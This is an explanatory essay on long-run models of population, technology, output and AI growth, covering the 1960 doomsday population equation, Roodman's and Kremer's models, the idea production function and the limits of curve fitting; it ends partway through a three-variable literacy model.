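# Modelling population, technology and AI: one linked trajectory or separate interacting variables

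## The quantities being modelled and the choices a modeller makes

Long-run growth models are sets of equations that describe how population, technology and economic output change over decades, centuries or millennia. Economists and demographers have long built them, and forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) now do too. Some models treat the whole human enterprise as one quantity that grows faster as it gets bigger. Others give population, technology and capital separate equations and let them affect one another. Many practical forecasts follow a single quantity and leave out the rest. Modellers who start from the same historical figures can produce forecasts for the next fifty years that range from near standstill to infinity, and much of that disagreement comes from choices they make before fitting the models to data.

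### What the models measure

Population is the easiest of the quantities to define and, for recent decades, to count, because states take censuses and register births and deaths. For earlier periods, historians work from the few ancient censuses, such as those of China and Rome, and from estimates of how many people a given kind of farming could feed. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, gathered such estimates into a series that reaches back a million years, and took rough margins of error from a database that climate modellers use. The margins are ±1% for 2000, ±25% for 1700, ±75% for 1 CE and ±100% for 10,000 BCE. Published series for the same dates rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because scholars have copied and adjusted one another's figures.

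Technology cannot be counted directly, as people can, so economists usually measure it by total factor productivity, written A, which is the output that a country gets from given amounts of labour, capital and land. They calculate its growth by taking the growth of output and subtracting the part explained by growth in the inputs. The remainder also includes gains that do not come from invention, such as those from workers moving from badly run firms to better ones.

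AI capability is even harder to measure. Forecasters' two main proxies are scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, and compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a system. A benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, so it must level off even if the underlying ability keeps improving. Compute has no such ceiling, but it measures an input rather than what a system can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates improvements in what AI systems can do from improvements in efficiency, which let the same hardware supply more AI labour. Reporting "AI progress" as one number combines the two.

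Gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, equals population times output per person. Roodman's series begins in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in total, and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion (both in 1990 dollars, adjusted for purchasing power). For most dates from 1 CE on, he relied on the economic historian Angus Maddison. In the gaps between Maddison's early benchmark years, he assumed that income per person rose and fell with population. As a result, world income per person in his series slips from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, although historians think average income in Europe rose after the Black Death because fewer people shared the land. A model fitted to premodern GWP is therefore close to a model of population alone, and the premodern figures provide little evidence on how income and population affected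 each other.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when its growth rate stays the same, so it always takes the same time to double. It grows hyperbolically when its growth rate rises with its size, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

Two series both equal 1 in year 0 and 2 in year 100. The first keeps doubling every 100 years. In the second, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the doublings take 100 years, then 50, then 25, then 12.5, and so on. The full infinite sequence of intervals adds up to 200 years, so the second series doubles infinitely many times before year 200. It becomes infinite at that date, which is called a finite-time singularity, and the model stops making sense there.

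| Year | Constant doubling time | Doubling time halves each time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 150 | 2.83 | 4 |
| 175 | 3.36 | 8 |
| 190 | 3.73 | 20 |
| 199 | 3.97 | 200 |
| 200 | 4 | infinite |

Halfway through the first century, the hyperbolic series is about 6% lower than the other. Nobody could tell them apart at that point with data as rough as the population figures for 1700.

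One equation covers both cases:

growth rate of y = s · y^B

Here y is the growing quantity, s is a constant, and B is the scale effect, the exponent that fixes how strongly the growth rate responds to size. At B = 0 the size drops out and growth is exponential at rate s. The second series in the table has B = 1 and s = 0.005, so it grows at 0.5% a year when y is 1, at 1% when y is 2 and at 2% when y is 4. For any B above 0 the solution is

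y = (s · B · (t_c − t))^(−1/B)

where t is time and t_c is the date of the singularity. Each doubling then takes 2^(−B) times as long as the previous one. Roodman prefers an estimate of B = 0.55 for GWP since 10,000 BCE, at which each doubling takes about 68% as long as the last. Even a tiny positive B ends in a singularity, because shrinking intervals of this kind always have a finite sum. It just takes longer: at B = 0.01 the date lies about 145 times the length of the first doubling away.

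### Three separate choices

A growth model can be deterministic and still have interacting variables, because a modeller decides separately how many quantities get an equation, which of them the model has to explain, and whether chance plays a part.

In a one-variable model, a single quantity, such as world population or gross world product (GWP), determines its own growth rate. An interacting model has separate equations for population, technology and other quantities, each of which can affect the others.

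A variable is endogenous if the model explains it and exogenous if the modeller feeds it in from outside. In Robert Solow's growth model of the 1950s, capital is endogenous because output feeds back into it, while labour and technology are exogenous and grow at assumed rates. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) shows how much this choice matters, using an example with no randomness. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, reinvestment doubles the first three inputs, which doubles output. If reinvestment doubles technology too, each input also yields twice as much, and output reaches 4. In the next generation the economy has four times as much to reinvest, so every input goes from 2 to 6 and output from 4 to 36. If technology is instead exogenous and stays at 1, with everything else unchanged,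 output goes 1, 2, 4, 8, which is plain exponential growth.

Whether to include chance is a separate choice. In a deterministic model, the starting point and the parameters fix the whole path. A stochastic model adds random shocks, so one starting point leads to a range of possible paths.

Roodman built both kinds of model that the simple sorting rules out. One is an interacting model with four endogenous variables (technology, capital, population and skills) and no randomness. He ran it twice, with population starting at 1 in both runs and the other inputs at 0.03117 in the first and 0.03107 in the second. After a long near-standstill, the first run exploded and the second decayed into poverty. A deterministic model can therefore be almost useless for prediction if nobody can measure the starting point to within a third of one per cent. His other model has a single variable, GWP, with a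 random shock at every instant. In twenty simulated histories from the same starting point in 10,000 BCE, one economy had exploded by 3000 BCE, while others had not taken off by 5000 CE.

| Model | Has its own equation | Exogenous | Random shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential trend | one quantity | its growth rate | no |
| World population equation of 1960 | population | nothing | no |
| Roodman's GWP model | GWP | nothing except a constant rate of depreciation | yes |
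| Solow's model | capital (and skills, in later versions) | labour and technology | no |
| Roodman's four-variable model | technology, capital, population, skills | nothing except constant rates of depreciation | no |

Some models also combine several variables with random shocks. Roodman mentions work by Lagerlöf in which random bursts of mortality, or "epidemics", disturb the path. He postponed adding chance to his own four-variable model because the mathematics is daunting.

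### The idea production function

Any model that makes technology endogenous needs an equation for it. Economists call this the idea production function, and in one common form it reads

growth of A = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

The left-hand side is the percentage growth rate of A, S is research effort, and α is a constant that sets the units. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured S by dividing research spending by the earnings of college graduates, which gives a number of "effective researchers".

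The exponent λ measures how much effort is wasted when many people search at once. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the growth. At λ = 0.75 they produce 1.68 times as much, because some duplicate one another's work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 as a conservative figure, at which a hundredfold rise in research effort speeds research up only about 30-fold. There is no agreed value. Bloom and colleagues used 1, partly because their measure of effort already gives less weight to less able, lower-paid researchers. When they tried 0.75, output per researcher still fell, about three-quarters as fast as with 1.

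The other exponent, β, measures how fast ideas get harder to find. At β = 0, a constant number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate indefinitely, as many growth models assumed. At β = 3, each doubling of A reduces the growth from a given research effort to an eighth of its previous level. US data are hard to reconcile with β = 0. Research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s while productivity growth held steady or declined, so growth per effective researcher fell by a factor of 41. Bloom and colleagues estimated β at 3.4 for the whole US economy, and Roodman quotes 3.1 from the journal version of their paper (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020).

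For computer chips they found a β of only 0.2, even though chip research is their best-known example of ideas getting harder to find. Keeping the number of transistors on a chip doubling every two years took 18 times as much research effort by 2014 as in 1971. The β is low because it compares the fall in research productivity with the progress made in the meantime, and chips improved quickly. Chip density grew by 35% a year while research productivity fell by about 7%, and 7 divided by 35 is 0.2. In the economy as a whole, productivity grew by about 1.5% a year while research productivity fell by about 5%. Crop yields gave values from 7.2 for corn to −0.9 on one of two measures for cotton. So β depends heavily on the field and on what one counts as A, and an estimate from one field is a poor guide to another.

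Technology grows at a constant rate only if S^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β, which gives

growth of A = λ · (growth of S) / β

With λ = 1, β = 3.4 and the measured 4.3% annual growth in research effort, this comes to about 1.3% a year. That is close to the actual 1.5%, but it isn't an independent check, because Bloom and colleagues calculated β from the same data. If S stops growing, A keeps rising, but its growth rate falls towards zero. For β near 3, A then grows roughly as the cube root of time.

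In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) writes R instead of S and leaves out α. He and others also use an older form with an exponent φ = 1 − β, so a β of 3 is equivalent to a φ of −2.

### What each choice implies for the future

The three main groups of forecasters make these choices out of habit. Demographers start from the number of people of each age and sex, apply rates of birth, death and migration, and move the population forward a year at a time. Income and technology enter, if at all, through the assumed rates, including the fall in births that accompanies rising wealth. AI forecasters mostly extrapolate past compute or benchmark scores, which treats the money, chips and researchers behind the trend as exogenous. Growth economists link population to technology, because more people means more researchers, who produce more technology for everyone.

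Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820. In the United Nations projections that Roodman cites, world population growth slows from about 1% a year to 0.7% by 2100, even in the high variant. If income per person worldwide grows at the US rate, adding the two trends gives long-run world economic growth of 2.5% a year or less. This calculation treats the two trends separately and doesn't let a bigger economy innovate faster, so it cannot produce an acceleration.

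Jones makes technology endogenous and keeps population exogenous. Research effort is then a fixed share of the population, and the long-run growth rate of income per person is proportional to the population growth rate. If population growth falls to zero, so eventually does growth in income per person. Jones attributes only about 20% of US growth since 1950 to population growth, and the rest to more education, better use of talent and a larger share of people doing research, none of which can rise for ever. He also names forces that could counteract this slowdown, including machines that replace people as researchers, which would let research effort (S in the idea production function) grow without more humans. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* accordingly treats efficiency gains as "population growth for AI labor".

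In Roodman's one-variable model, output drives its own growth, and it explodes when the parameter B is positive. Starting from gross world product in 2019, the median explosion date is 2047, and the probability of no explosion is about 1 in 10^69 if the equation is right. Two other selections from the same data moved the median to 2041 and 2060. Roodman does not expect infinite output in any year. He takes the result to suggest that the system is unstable and that output could spike or plunge.

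## One curve for all of history: the 1960 population equation

Sixty years before Roodman fitted a self-accelerating equation to world output, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted one to world population in *Doomsday*, published in *Science*. They assumed that the number of people alive determines how fast the population grows. From two thousand years of estimates, they calculated that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

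### From cooperation to an equation

The derivation starts from births and deaths. If a is the number of births per person per year minus the number of deaths per person per year, a population of N people grows by

dN/dt = a · N

If a is constant, growth is exponential. Biologists usually let a fall as N rises, because a crowded population attracts predators and its members compete for food. The simplest version, a = a₀ − a₁·N, gives an S-shaped curve that levels off at a₀/a₁. It fits the growth of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well.

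Von Foerster and colleagues accepted this for creatures that cannot communicate, since each competes with all the others. But people can talk, form coalitions and pool what they know. In the extreme case, humanity behaves like a single player in a game against nature, and a larger coalition plays the game better. They therefore argued that a should rise with N for humans.

That argument settles only the direction of the effect. For its size they "tentatively" chose a power of N, a = a₀·N^(1/k), and left a₀ and k for the data to fix. Substituting this into the first equation gives

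dN/dt = a₀ · N^(1 + 1/k)

Divided by N, this is the general growth equation of the previous section with s = a₀ and a scale effect B of 1/k, so its solution is

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k, with K = (k/a₀)^k

The authors named t₀, the date of the singularity, "doomsday".

The equation reaches infinity because of its power law, not because of the cooperation argument. A growth rate that rises with population but never exceeds, say, 3% a year fits that argument equally well, and it leads to fast exponential growth with no singularity.

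### The fit and its date

The team collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They came from a United Nations bulletin, demographic books of the 1930s and 1940s, and a number of encyclopaedias and almanacs. The authors threw out figures that looked like copies of one another and left the 1958 figure out of the calculation. A least-squares fit gave

- t₀ = 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years
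- K = 1.79 × 10¹¹, plus or minus 0.14 × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990, plus or minus 0.009

The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. Since k is very close to 1, the yearly increase is nearly proportional to the square of the population, so a population twice as large adds about four times as many people a year.

The decimal .87 corresponds to 13 November, von Foerster's birthday. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, calls the choice of day a joke. It almost certainly was, because the estimate's margin of five and a half years either way is too wide to identify a day.

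On this curve, each doubling of the population takes about half of the time left before t₀. The paper gives the fraction as 0.445, but its formula gives 0.503. From the start of 1960, the next three doublings take 34, 17 and 8 years.

Von Foerster and colleagues thought the date at which their curve reaches infinity was fairly safe. They wrote that Charlemagne could have calculated it to within 300 years from the evidence available to him, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They claimed to be accurate to within about ten years, because they had to extend the curve only 4% beyond the last observation. But that 4% is a share of elapsed time, and nearly all of the growth lies in the part of the curve for which they had no data. The curve rises from 95 million people in year 1 to 2.8 billion in 1960, slightly under five doublings, and then doubles infinitely often in the remaining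 67 years.

Extending the curve backwards also gives an odd result. It puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, roughly eight times the age then estimated for the universe. The paper presents this as entertainment and concedes that the assumption of a communicating population is meaningless that far back.

### Objections, and what the authors wanted

*Science* printed several letters about the paper in 1961, and some of the writers called it "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". The demographer Ansley Coale wrote one of the letters. Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End* describes the debate as rich and at times petty. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the critics complained that the model made too little allowance for practical limits on how fast a human population can grow.

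A population cannot grow faster than its birth rate, even if nobody dies. In 1960 the world had roughly 35 births a year for every 1,000 people, which caps growth at 3.5%. The growth rate along the curve is 0.99/(t₀ − t), and it passes 3.5% in 1998. After that, the population would have fallen behind the curve even with no deaths and the 1960 birth rate. The equation misses this limit because it combines births and deaths into a single number, a. Most of the acceleration since the eighteenth century came from falling death rates, which can't go below zero.

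Another objection is that the coalition argument needs people who are in touch with one another, and the inhabitants of Tasmania, Hawaii and Central Asia in the year 1000 plainly were not. Korotayev, in *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Development*, reports that social scientists tended to dismiss such models as the "demographic adventures of physicists", and he concedes that nobody proposing them had given a convincing answer. His own answer is that most people lived in a connected belt of societies across Eurasia and North Africa, along which crops, livestock, the plough and iron-working spread. Tasmania, with about 4,000 inhabitants, hardly affected the total. This is a fair defence of adding everyone up. But techniques that take centuries to travel do not make a continent act as a single player, so his claim is much weaker than the one in *Doomsday*.

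Von Foerster and his co-authors defended both their mathematics and their conclusion. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists their last contribution to the exchange, from April 1962, as "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". To demographers, a projection works out what follows if stated rates continue, while a forecast is a claim about what will happen. The 1960 paper contains both. Its subtitle is a projection, because the infinite population depends on growth continuing as it had for two millennia. The passage about Charlemagne and Napoleon is a forecast, because it claims to predict doomsday to within about ten years.

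In their closing pages, von Foerster and his co-authors made clear that they did not regard the path as fixed. They reasoned that food would not be the constraint, because technology had kept up with population for a hundred generations and would probably do so for three more. They expected their great-great-grandchildren to be "squeezed to death" rather than to starve. To prevent this, they proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold births equal to deaths. At 1960 life expectancy, this meant roughly halving the birth rate, to just over two children per family. They mentioned legislation, heavy taxes on larger families and the loss of tax deductions as existing proposals. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really expect the population to become infinite and was using the equation to get attention.

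The proposal is hard to reconcile with the model. If people can see the curve and change their fertility in response, fertility is a separate variable, which the 1960 equation does not include.

### The curve against the count

For the start of 1960 the time left is 2026.87 − 1960 = 66.87 years. Raised to the power 0.99 this is 64.1, and 179 billion divided by 64.1 is 2.79 billion. The same calculation for later years, set beside United Nations estimates, gives:

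| Start of year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) | Equation relative to actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 7% too low |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 11% too low |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 7% too low |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.6 | equal |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 12% too high |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 3.4 times too high |

For more than thirty years the real population was larger than the formula predicted, though critics had called the formula absurd. In 1975 the mathematician James Serrin asked in *Science* whether doomsday was on target. Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" there in 1987. The world's population passed 5 billion that year, while the equation had predicted late 1989. According to IBTimes UK, the equation was closer to the actual population during the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections.

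By then, however, population growth no longer followed the equation. World population growth peaked at about 2.1% a year in the late 1960s, when the equation predicted only 1.7%. The predicted rate kept rising while the actual rate fell, and the two crossed at about 1.9% in the mid-1970s, when Serrin asked his question. Because of the faster growth in the 1960s, total population stayed above the curve until about 1994, so anyone who compared only totals noticed the failure almost twenty years late. By 2020 the equation predicted growth of 14% a year, and the actual figure was about 1%.

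The forecast returned to the news in the weeks before the date. The Hungarian article *Két hét múlva világvége?* ("End of the world in two weeks?", Origo, 2026) blames its failure on the assumption that human cooperation would drive endless population growth. It says population grew because medicine, hygiene and better food kept more children alive, and that families then chose to have fewer. It describes the forecast as exponential growth to infinity, a common mistake, since exponential growth doesn't reach infinity at any finite date. It also cites the United Nations' current projection of a peak at 10.3 billion in 2084. IBTimes UK adds that the global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. That is almost exactly the cut the 1960 paper called for, and it happened without a worldwide peoplo-stat.

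### Later versions of the single curve

The idea outlived its date. Fowler (1983), in *Binary Population Growth Processes*, worked out the mathematics of a version in which growth depends on exactly the square of the population. Korotayev carried the method over to world output. Using Maddison's estimates of gross world product from year 1 to 1973, in billions of 1990 dollars, he found a close match with

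G = 17,355,487 / (2005.56 − t)²

The squared denominator makes this a "quadratic hyperbola", which rises more steeply than the population curve. The fit has an R² of 0.9986, where 1 would be perfect. The curve becomes infinite on Saturday, 23 July 2005. Korotayev presented the date as a joke in the spirit of the 1960 paper, since Maddison published the data only in 2001 and growth had slowed after the early 1970s. For 2000 the formula gives $561 trillion, about fifteen times the real figure.

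He justified the square by assuming that income per person above subsistence rises in proportion to population, because more people invent more. The surplus part of total output then rises with population squared. His full model gives population and technology separate roles, and the single curve is a shorthand for it.

Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, refitted the population curve with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted 1/N, rather than N, against time. If k = 1, then 1/N = (t₀ − t)/K, so hyperbolic growth appears as a straight line that falls to zero at the singularity. From about 1800 to 2000 the points lie close to a straight line, which reaches zero in 2030, only three years after the date given by the 1960 equation.

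Before 1700, though, the points follow a different line, about a quarter as steep. Had that pattern continued, the singularity would fall in 3130, and the world would have about 0.8 billion people today. Yakovenko dates the change to 1693 and attributes it to fossil fuels. It brought the projected singularity forward by eleven centuries. This undercuts the claim about Charlemagne, because his best estimate from accurate data for his own era would have been a date in the fourth millennium.

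After 2000 the points bend away from the line, because population is growing more slowly than a hyperbola requires. Yakovenko replaced the formula with

N = C / √((2030 − t)² + 32²), with C = 2.63 × 10¹¹

which follows the hyperbola closely until the singularity is a few decades away and then rounds it off into a peak. Population reaches its maximum of 8.23 billion in 2030. Since the curve is symmetrical, it falls back to 5.82 billion by 2062, the value it had in 1998.

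Yakovenko fitted World Bank figures, which run slightly below those of the United Nations, but the UN already put the world at about 8.2 billion in 2025. The decline is harder to believe than the peak. Losing 2.4 billion people in 32 years means losing 75 million a year, and only about 60 million people a year die now. Even if births stopped in 2030, the population would fall that fast only if deaths rose as it aged. Yakovenko writes that a delay of a decade or two would not alter his main findings. But the downward half of his curve comes from the symmetry of a square root, and he did not check it against the number of people who could be born or die.

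### Why a high R² says little about the cause

R² compares a curve's errors with the spread of the data. It equals 1 minus the ratio of two sums, the squared gaps between the data and the curve over the squared gaps between the data and their average. When a series rises from nearly nothing to something enormous, the spread is huge and comes mostly from the last few points, so any curve that gets those points right scores close to 1.

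Korotayev's fit is a good example. For year 1 his formula gives a world output of $4.3 billion. Shared among the roughly 200 million people then alive, that comes to about $20 a year each, when Roodman's series has people living on $400 as early as 10,000 BCE. The curve is too low by a factor of about twenty. This barely affects R², because an error of $100 billion is tiny beside the $16 trillion of 1973. (His full model includes subsistence income, and so avoids the problem.)

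A straight line fits recent population just as well. Fitted to the UN figures for every tenth year from 1960 to 2020, it has an R² of about 0.998, but extended backwards it gives a population of zero in 1925. Successive population figures are also far from independent tests, since most people counted in one year were also counted the year before.

A good fit doesn't establish the date of the singularity either. Yakovenko cites work by Johansen and Sornette, who tried singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050 on data up to 2000. All three gave decent fits, with k at 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 respectively. *Doomsday* has the population going to infinity. The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza modified the same hyperbola so that population levels off, and Yakovenko modified it so that population peaks and collapses. The three curves are hard to tell apart in the nineteenth century but differ sharply in the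 twenty-first. *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model*, an interactive web page, adds a term to the equation that slows growth at high numbers and encourages readers to adjust the settings until they find a good-looking fit.

Very different causes can also produce the same equation. Yakovenko derives it from a feedback between population and what he calls "fitness", meaning knowledge, technology and infrastructure. The demographer Joel Cohen reached it by assuming that more people raise the number the Earth can support. Corsi and Sornette reached it in a study of financial bubbles, with the price of an asset in place of fitness and the money invested in place of people. Yakovenko supports his emphasis on fossil fuels with the nearly straight-line relation between population and atmospheric carbon dioxide from 1700 to 2000, about 17.7 parts per million for each extra billion people. But any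 two series that climb slowly and then steeply over the same three centuries will give nearly a straight line when plotted against each other. To tell these explanations apart, a modeller has to measure technology, births and deaths separately, because total population alone can't distinguish them.

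## How population and technology drive each other

The hyperbola of 1960 also follows from two ordinary assumptions, neither of which presupposes hyperbolic growth. Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) takes one from Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that a population grows until its members have only just enough to live on. On that view, a better plough eventually feeds more people but makes nobody richer for long. The other assumption, which Kremer took from the economists Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon, is that more people have more ideas. Working out crop rotation takes the same effort whether ten people or ten million adopt it, and one farmer's use of it doesn't stop another from using it.

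### From two assumptions to one curve

Let Y be output, N the number of people and A the level of technology. The quantity of land is fixed at 1. Land's share in output, v, measures how quickly the output added by each extra worker falls as more people work the same land.

1. Output is Y = A · N^(1−v), so income per person is y = A · N^(−v).
2. Population adjusts at once until y equals the subsistence income ȳ, so N = (A/ȳ)^(1/v).
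3. It follows that growth of N = (growth of A) / v.
4. Everyone has the same chance of a useful idea, so growth of A = g · N, where g is research productivity per person.
5. Putting line 4 into line 3 gives growth of N = (g/v) · N.

Line 5 is the 1960 equation with a scale effect B of 1, and it reaches infinity at a finite date. The acceleration needs both links. If technology grew at a constant rate regardless of population, line 3 would give exponential growth.

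*Mathematical Modeling of Biological and Social Evolutionary Macrotrends* (Grinin, Markov and Korotayev, 2014) gives a numerical example. When population grows from 10 million to 100 million, ten times as many potential inventors build on techniques that can feed ten times as many people. The yearly increase in the number of people the Earth can support is therefore a hundred times as large. The equation applies to everyone who can learn from one another, not to single countries. Kremer points out that Belgium was richer than Zaire, despite having fewer people, because it could use inventions from everywhere.

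Kremer also tried the more general idea production function, with its exponents λ and β and with the number of people as research effort. The same algebra then makes the growth rate proportional to a power of N, with

B = λ − v · β

The singularity therefore depends on three numbers that nobody has measured for most of history. Kremer put land's share, v, at no more than about a third. If λ is 1 and v is a third, B is zero when β is 3. The journal version of Bloom and colleagues' paper has a β of 3.1, which makes B −0.03, so population growth would slow very slightly as population rose. But if capital also grows with output, land's share could be nearer a tenth, and the same β makes B 0.69.

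Kremer's figures were λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6. He got them by requiring B to equal 1 and assuming that technology grows by 2% a year when population grows by 1%. His β is far lower than Bloom and colleagues' largely because he counted people, while they counted effective researchers, whose number grew much faster.

### The same feedback without a singularity

The demographer Ronald Lee linked population and technology five years before Kremer, in a model where growth accelerates forever without reaching infinity. As in Kremer's model, population growth rises with output per person, and technology advances faster when there are more people. Lee based the second link on Ester Boserup's argument that crowding forces farmers to adopt more productive methods. Kremer objected that rising incomes should then have eased the pressure and slowed invention, but income growth and invention sped up together.

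The two models end differently because they express the feedback differently. Kremer made the growth rate proportional to population. Lee made the growth rates of population and technology each a sum of terms in the logarithms of both. Roodman notes that Lee's solutions are double exponentials, which means that the logarithm of population grows exponentially. Such a curve keeps getting steeper but is finite at every date.

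One-variable versions of the two rules show how hard they are to tell apart. Both populations below start at 2 and initially grow by 0.5% a year. One has a growth rate proportional to N, while the other's is proportional to the logarithm of N, so each doubling adds 0.5 percentage points to it.

| Year | Growth proportional to N | Growth proportional to log N |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 50 | 2.67 | 2.70 |
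| 100 | 4 | 4.16 |
| 150 | 8 | 7.73 |
| 175 | 16 | 11.6 |
| 190 | 40 | 15.3 |
| 200 | infinite | 18.8 |

The two columns stay within 5% of each other for 150 years. Published estimates of world population in 1700 differ by more than that, with *A world population growth model* (Taagepera, 2014) giving a range of 603 to 679 million. So an observer in year 150 who had proved that the feedback existed still couldn't tell whether a singularity was fifty years away.

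The simple logarithmic rule doesn't fit the longer record, because it adds the same amount to the growth rate each time population doubles. In the estimates Kremer used, population doubled more than five times between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, from 4 million to 170 million, while its yearly growth rate rose by only about 0.05 percentage points. Between 1900 and 1960, population didn't quite double, but the growth rate rose by 1.2 points. Kremer's rule fits much better up to 1960. Lee's full model is more flexible because it has a separate equation for technology. It also includes a term by which advancing technology slows population growth, which Roodman reads as a possible explanation of the fall in fertility.

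### Kremer's evidence from world population

Kremer tested line 5 on 37 intervals between one million BCE and 1990, comparing the average yearly population growth rate in each with the population at its start. Each extra billion people went with about 0.52 percentage points more growth a year, whereas the two would be unrelated if technology advanced independently of population. The fit also passed almost exactly through zero, as line 5 requires. The pattern held before the Industrial Revolution, with growth averaging 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE and 0.073% from then until 1600.

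He then estimated the exponent from the data. Using figures through 1960, which leave out the slowdown that followed, he found a scale effect B of 1.22 with a standard error of 0.112, which means each doubling takes about 43% as long as the one before. His other three versions, which changed the end date or the weight given to long intervals, gave values from 0.91 to 1.43, and he advised treating all of them with caution.

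Roodman objects that Kremer's regression treats the errors in different intervals as independent. When past growth affects later growth, a plague in one century alters growth in all later ones. A regression that ignores this will tend to underestimate extreme outcomes, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than 0.112 indicates. Critics have also disputed the early population figures.

The regression leaves out technology, which matters more than either objection. The population curve would look the same if technology had sped up by itself and population had merely grown to match. Grinin and his co-authors say that Kremer did not directly test the claim that more people invent more, but that their own test supports it.

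Kremer calculated that if population had no effect on technological growth, β would have to be about −3, and a doubling of technology would make its growth rate eight times as high. Technology had roughly doubled since the Second World War without such a rise in its growth rate. He couldn't rule out that β was −3 for most of history and changed recently, but he thought it far-fetched that ideas would stop leading to further ideas just as science became systematic. His judgement is reasonable, though it relies on evidence from the twentieth century to reject an explanation of the previous ten thousand years.

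### Five pieces of land

Kremer's other test does involve technology. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges joining the world's main regions. People in the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island then had almost no contact with the Old World until after 1492. If all five regions began with similar techniques and population densities, the larger ones had more inventors and should have advanced faster. Kremer compared the regions in about 1500.

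| Region | Land (million km²) | People (millions) | People per km² | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | the most advanced |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | farming, cities, elaborate calendars |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | hunting and gathering, with boomerangs and polished stone tools |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | no boomerang, spear-thrower or fire-making |
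| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | 0 | inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the seas rose |

The regions rank in exactly the same order by land area as by technology. If the two were unrelated, the rankings would match one time in 24 for the four inhabited regions and one time in 120 for all five.

This is good evidence against the idea that technology advances at the same pace everywhere regardless of population. But the one-in-24 chance of an exact match is only just below the conventional 5% threshold, and it depends on every rank being right. If two regions next to each other in the ranking had changed places, the chance of a match at least that close would have been one in six. Kremer also ranked the technologies himself, knowing the land areas, which could have influenced his ranking. Finally, four or five cases cannot separate the effect of population from the effects of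 other features of a large landmass, such as more kinds of climate and more wild plants and animals worth domesticating. Those features could have caused both more people and better tools.

Tasmania fits the ranking but contradicts the equation in line 4, where technology can only grow, however slowly, even in the smallest population. Archaeologists have found that Tasmanians once made bone tools and later lost the skill. Kremer suggested adding a rate at which knowledge decays, which would make small groups stagnate or die out, but he considered this unimportant for the world as a whole.

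Kremer also tried to predict the population densities themselves, with worse results. To get the Old World from its starting density to 4.85 people per square kilometre by 1500, g/v has to be more than six times the value from his population regression. With this higher value, the equation predicts a density of 0.056 for the Americas, against an actual 0.36, and an infinite Old World population in about 1570. He raised the prediction for the Americas to about 0.2 by assuming a larger population in 10,000 BCE and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region. The comparison supports the direction of the effect but is very weak evidence about the size of B.

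### Models with more parts

Line 2 assumes that population responds instantly to new technology, which cannot be right once technology improves quickly. Kremer therefore replaced the fixed subsistence income with a curve that links population growth to income. Population growth is negative near zero income, rises as people get richer, peaks, and then falls. While technology improves slowly, a little extra income is enough to make population keep pace, so living standards barely change. As technology improves faster, population must also grow faster to hold income down, and this requires gradually higher income. Eventually technology improves too quickly for even the peak rate of population growth to hold income down. Income then rises rapidly and population growth declines.

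So the same feedback that produces the hyperbola also ends it, and the model accounts for both nearly flat income before 1800 and slower population growth after 1960. It requires a whole curve in place of one number. Kremer took the curve's downward half from other economists' work on fertility and did not fit it to data.

#### Literacy as a third variable

Korotayev and his collaborators used a surplus S, the income each person has above subsistence. In their basic model, the growth rate of population N is proportional to S, and the growth rate of S is proportional to N. Dividing one equation by the other shows that S rises in proportion to N. The model therefore implies that the surplus in year 1 was about a twentieth of its level in the 1970s, and that income per person, which is subsistence plus S, would have looked flat for most of that time. This version, from Korotayev's *A Compact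 Macromodel of World System Evolution*, leaves out the demographic transition.

Korotaev, Malkov and Khalturina (2005), in *Mathematical model of world population, economics, technology and education grouth* (the first author is Korotayev under another spelling), went on to a model with three equations for the last two millennia. *Analytical properties of a three-compartmental dynamical demographic model* (2015) sets out a version in which L is the literate share of the population:

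- growth of N = a · S · (1 − L)
- growth of S = b · N
- growth of L = c · S · (1 − L)

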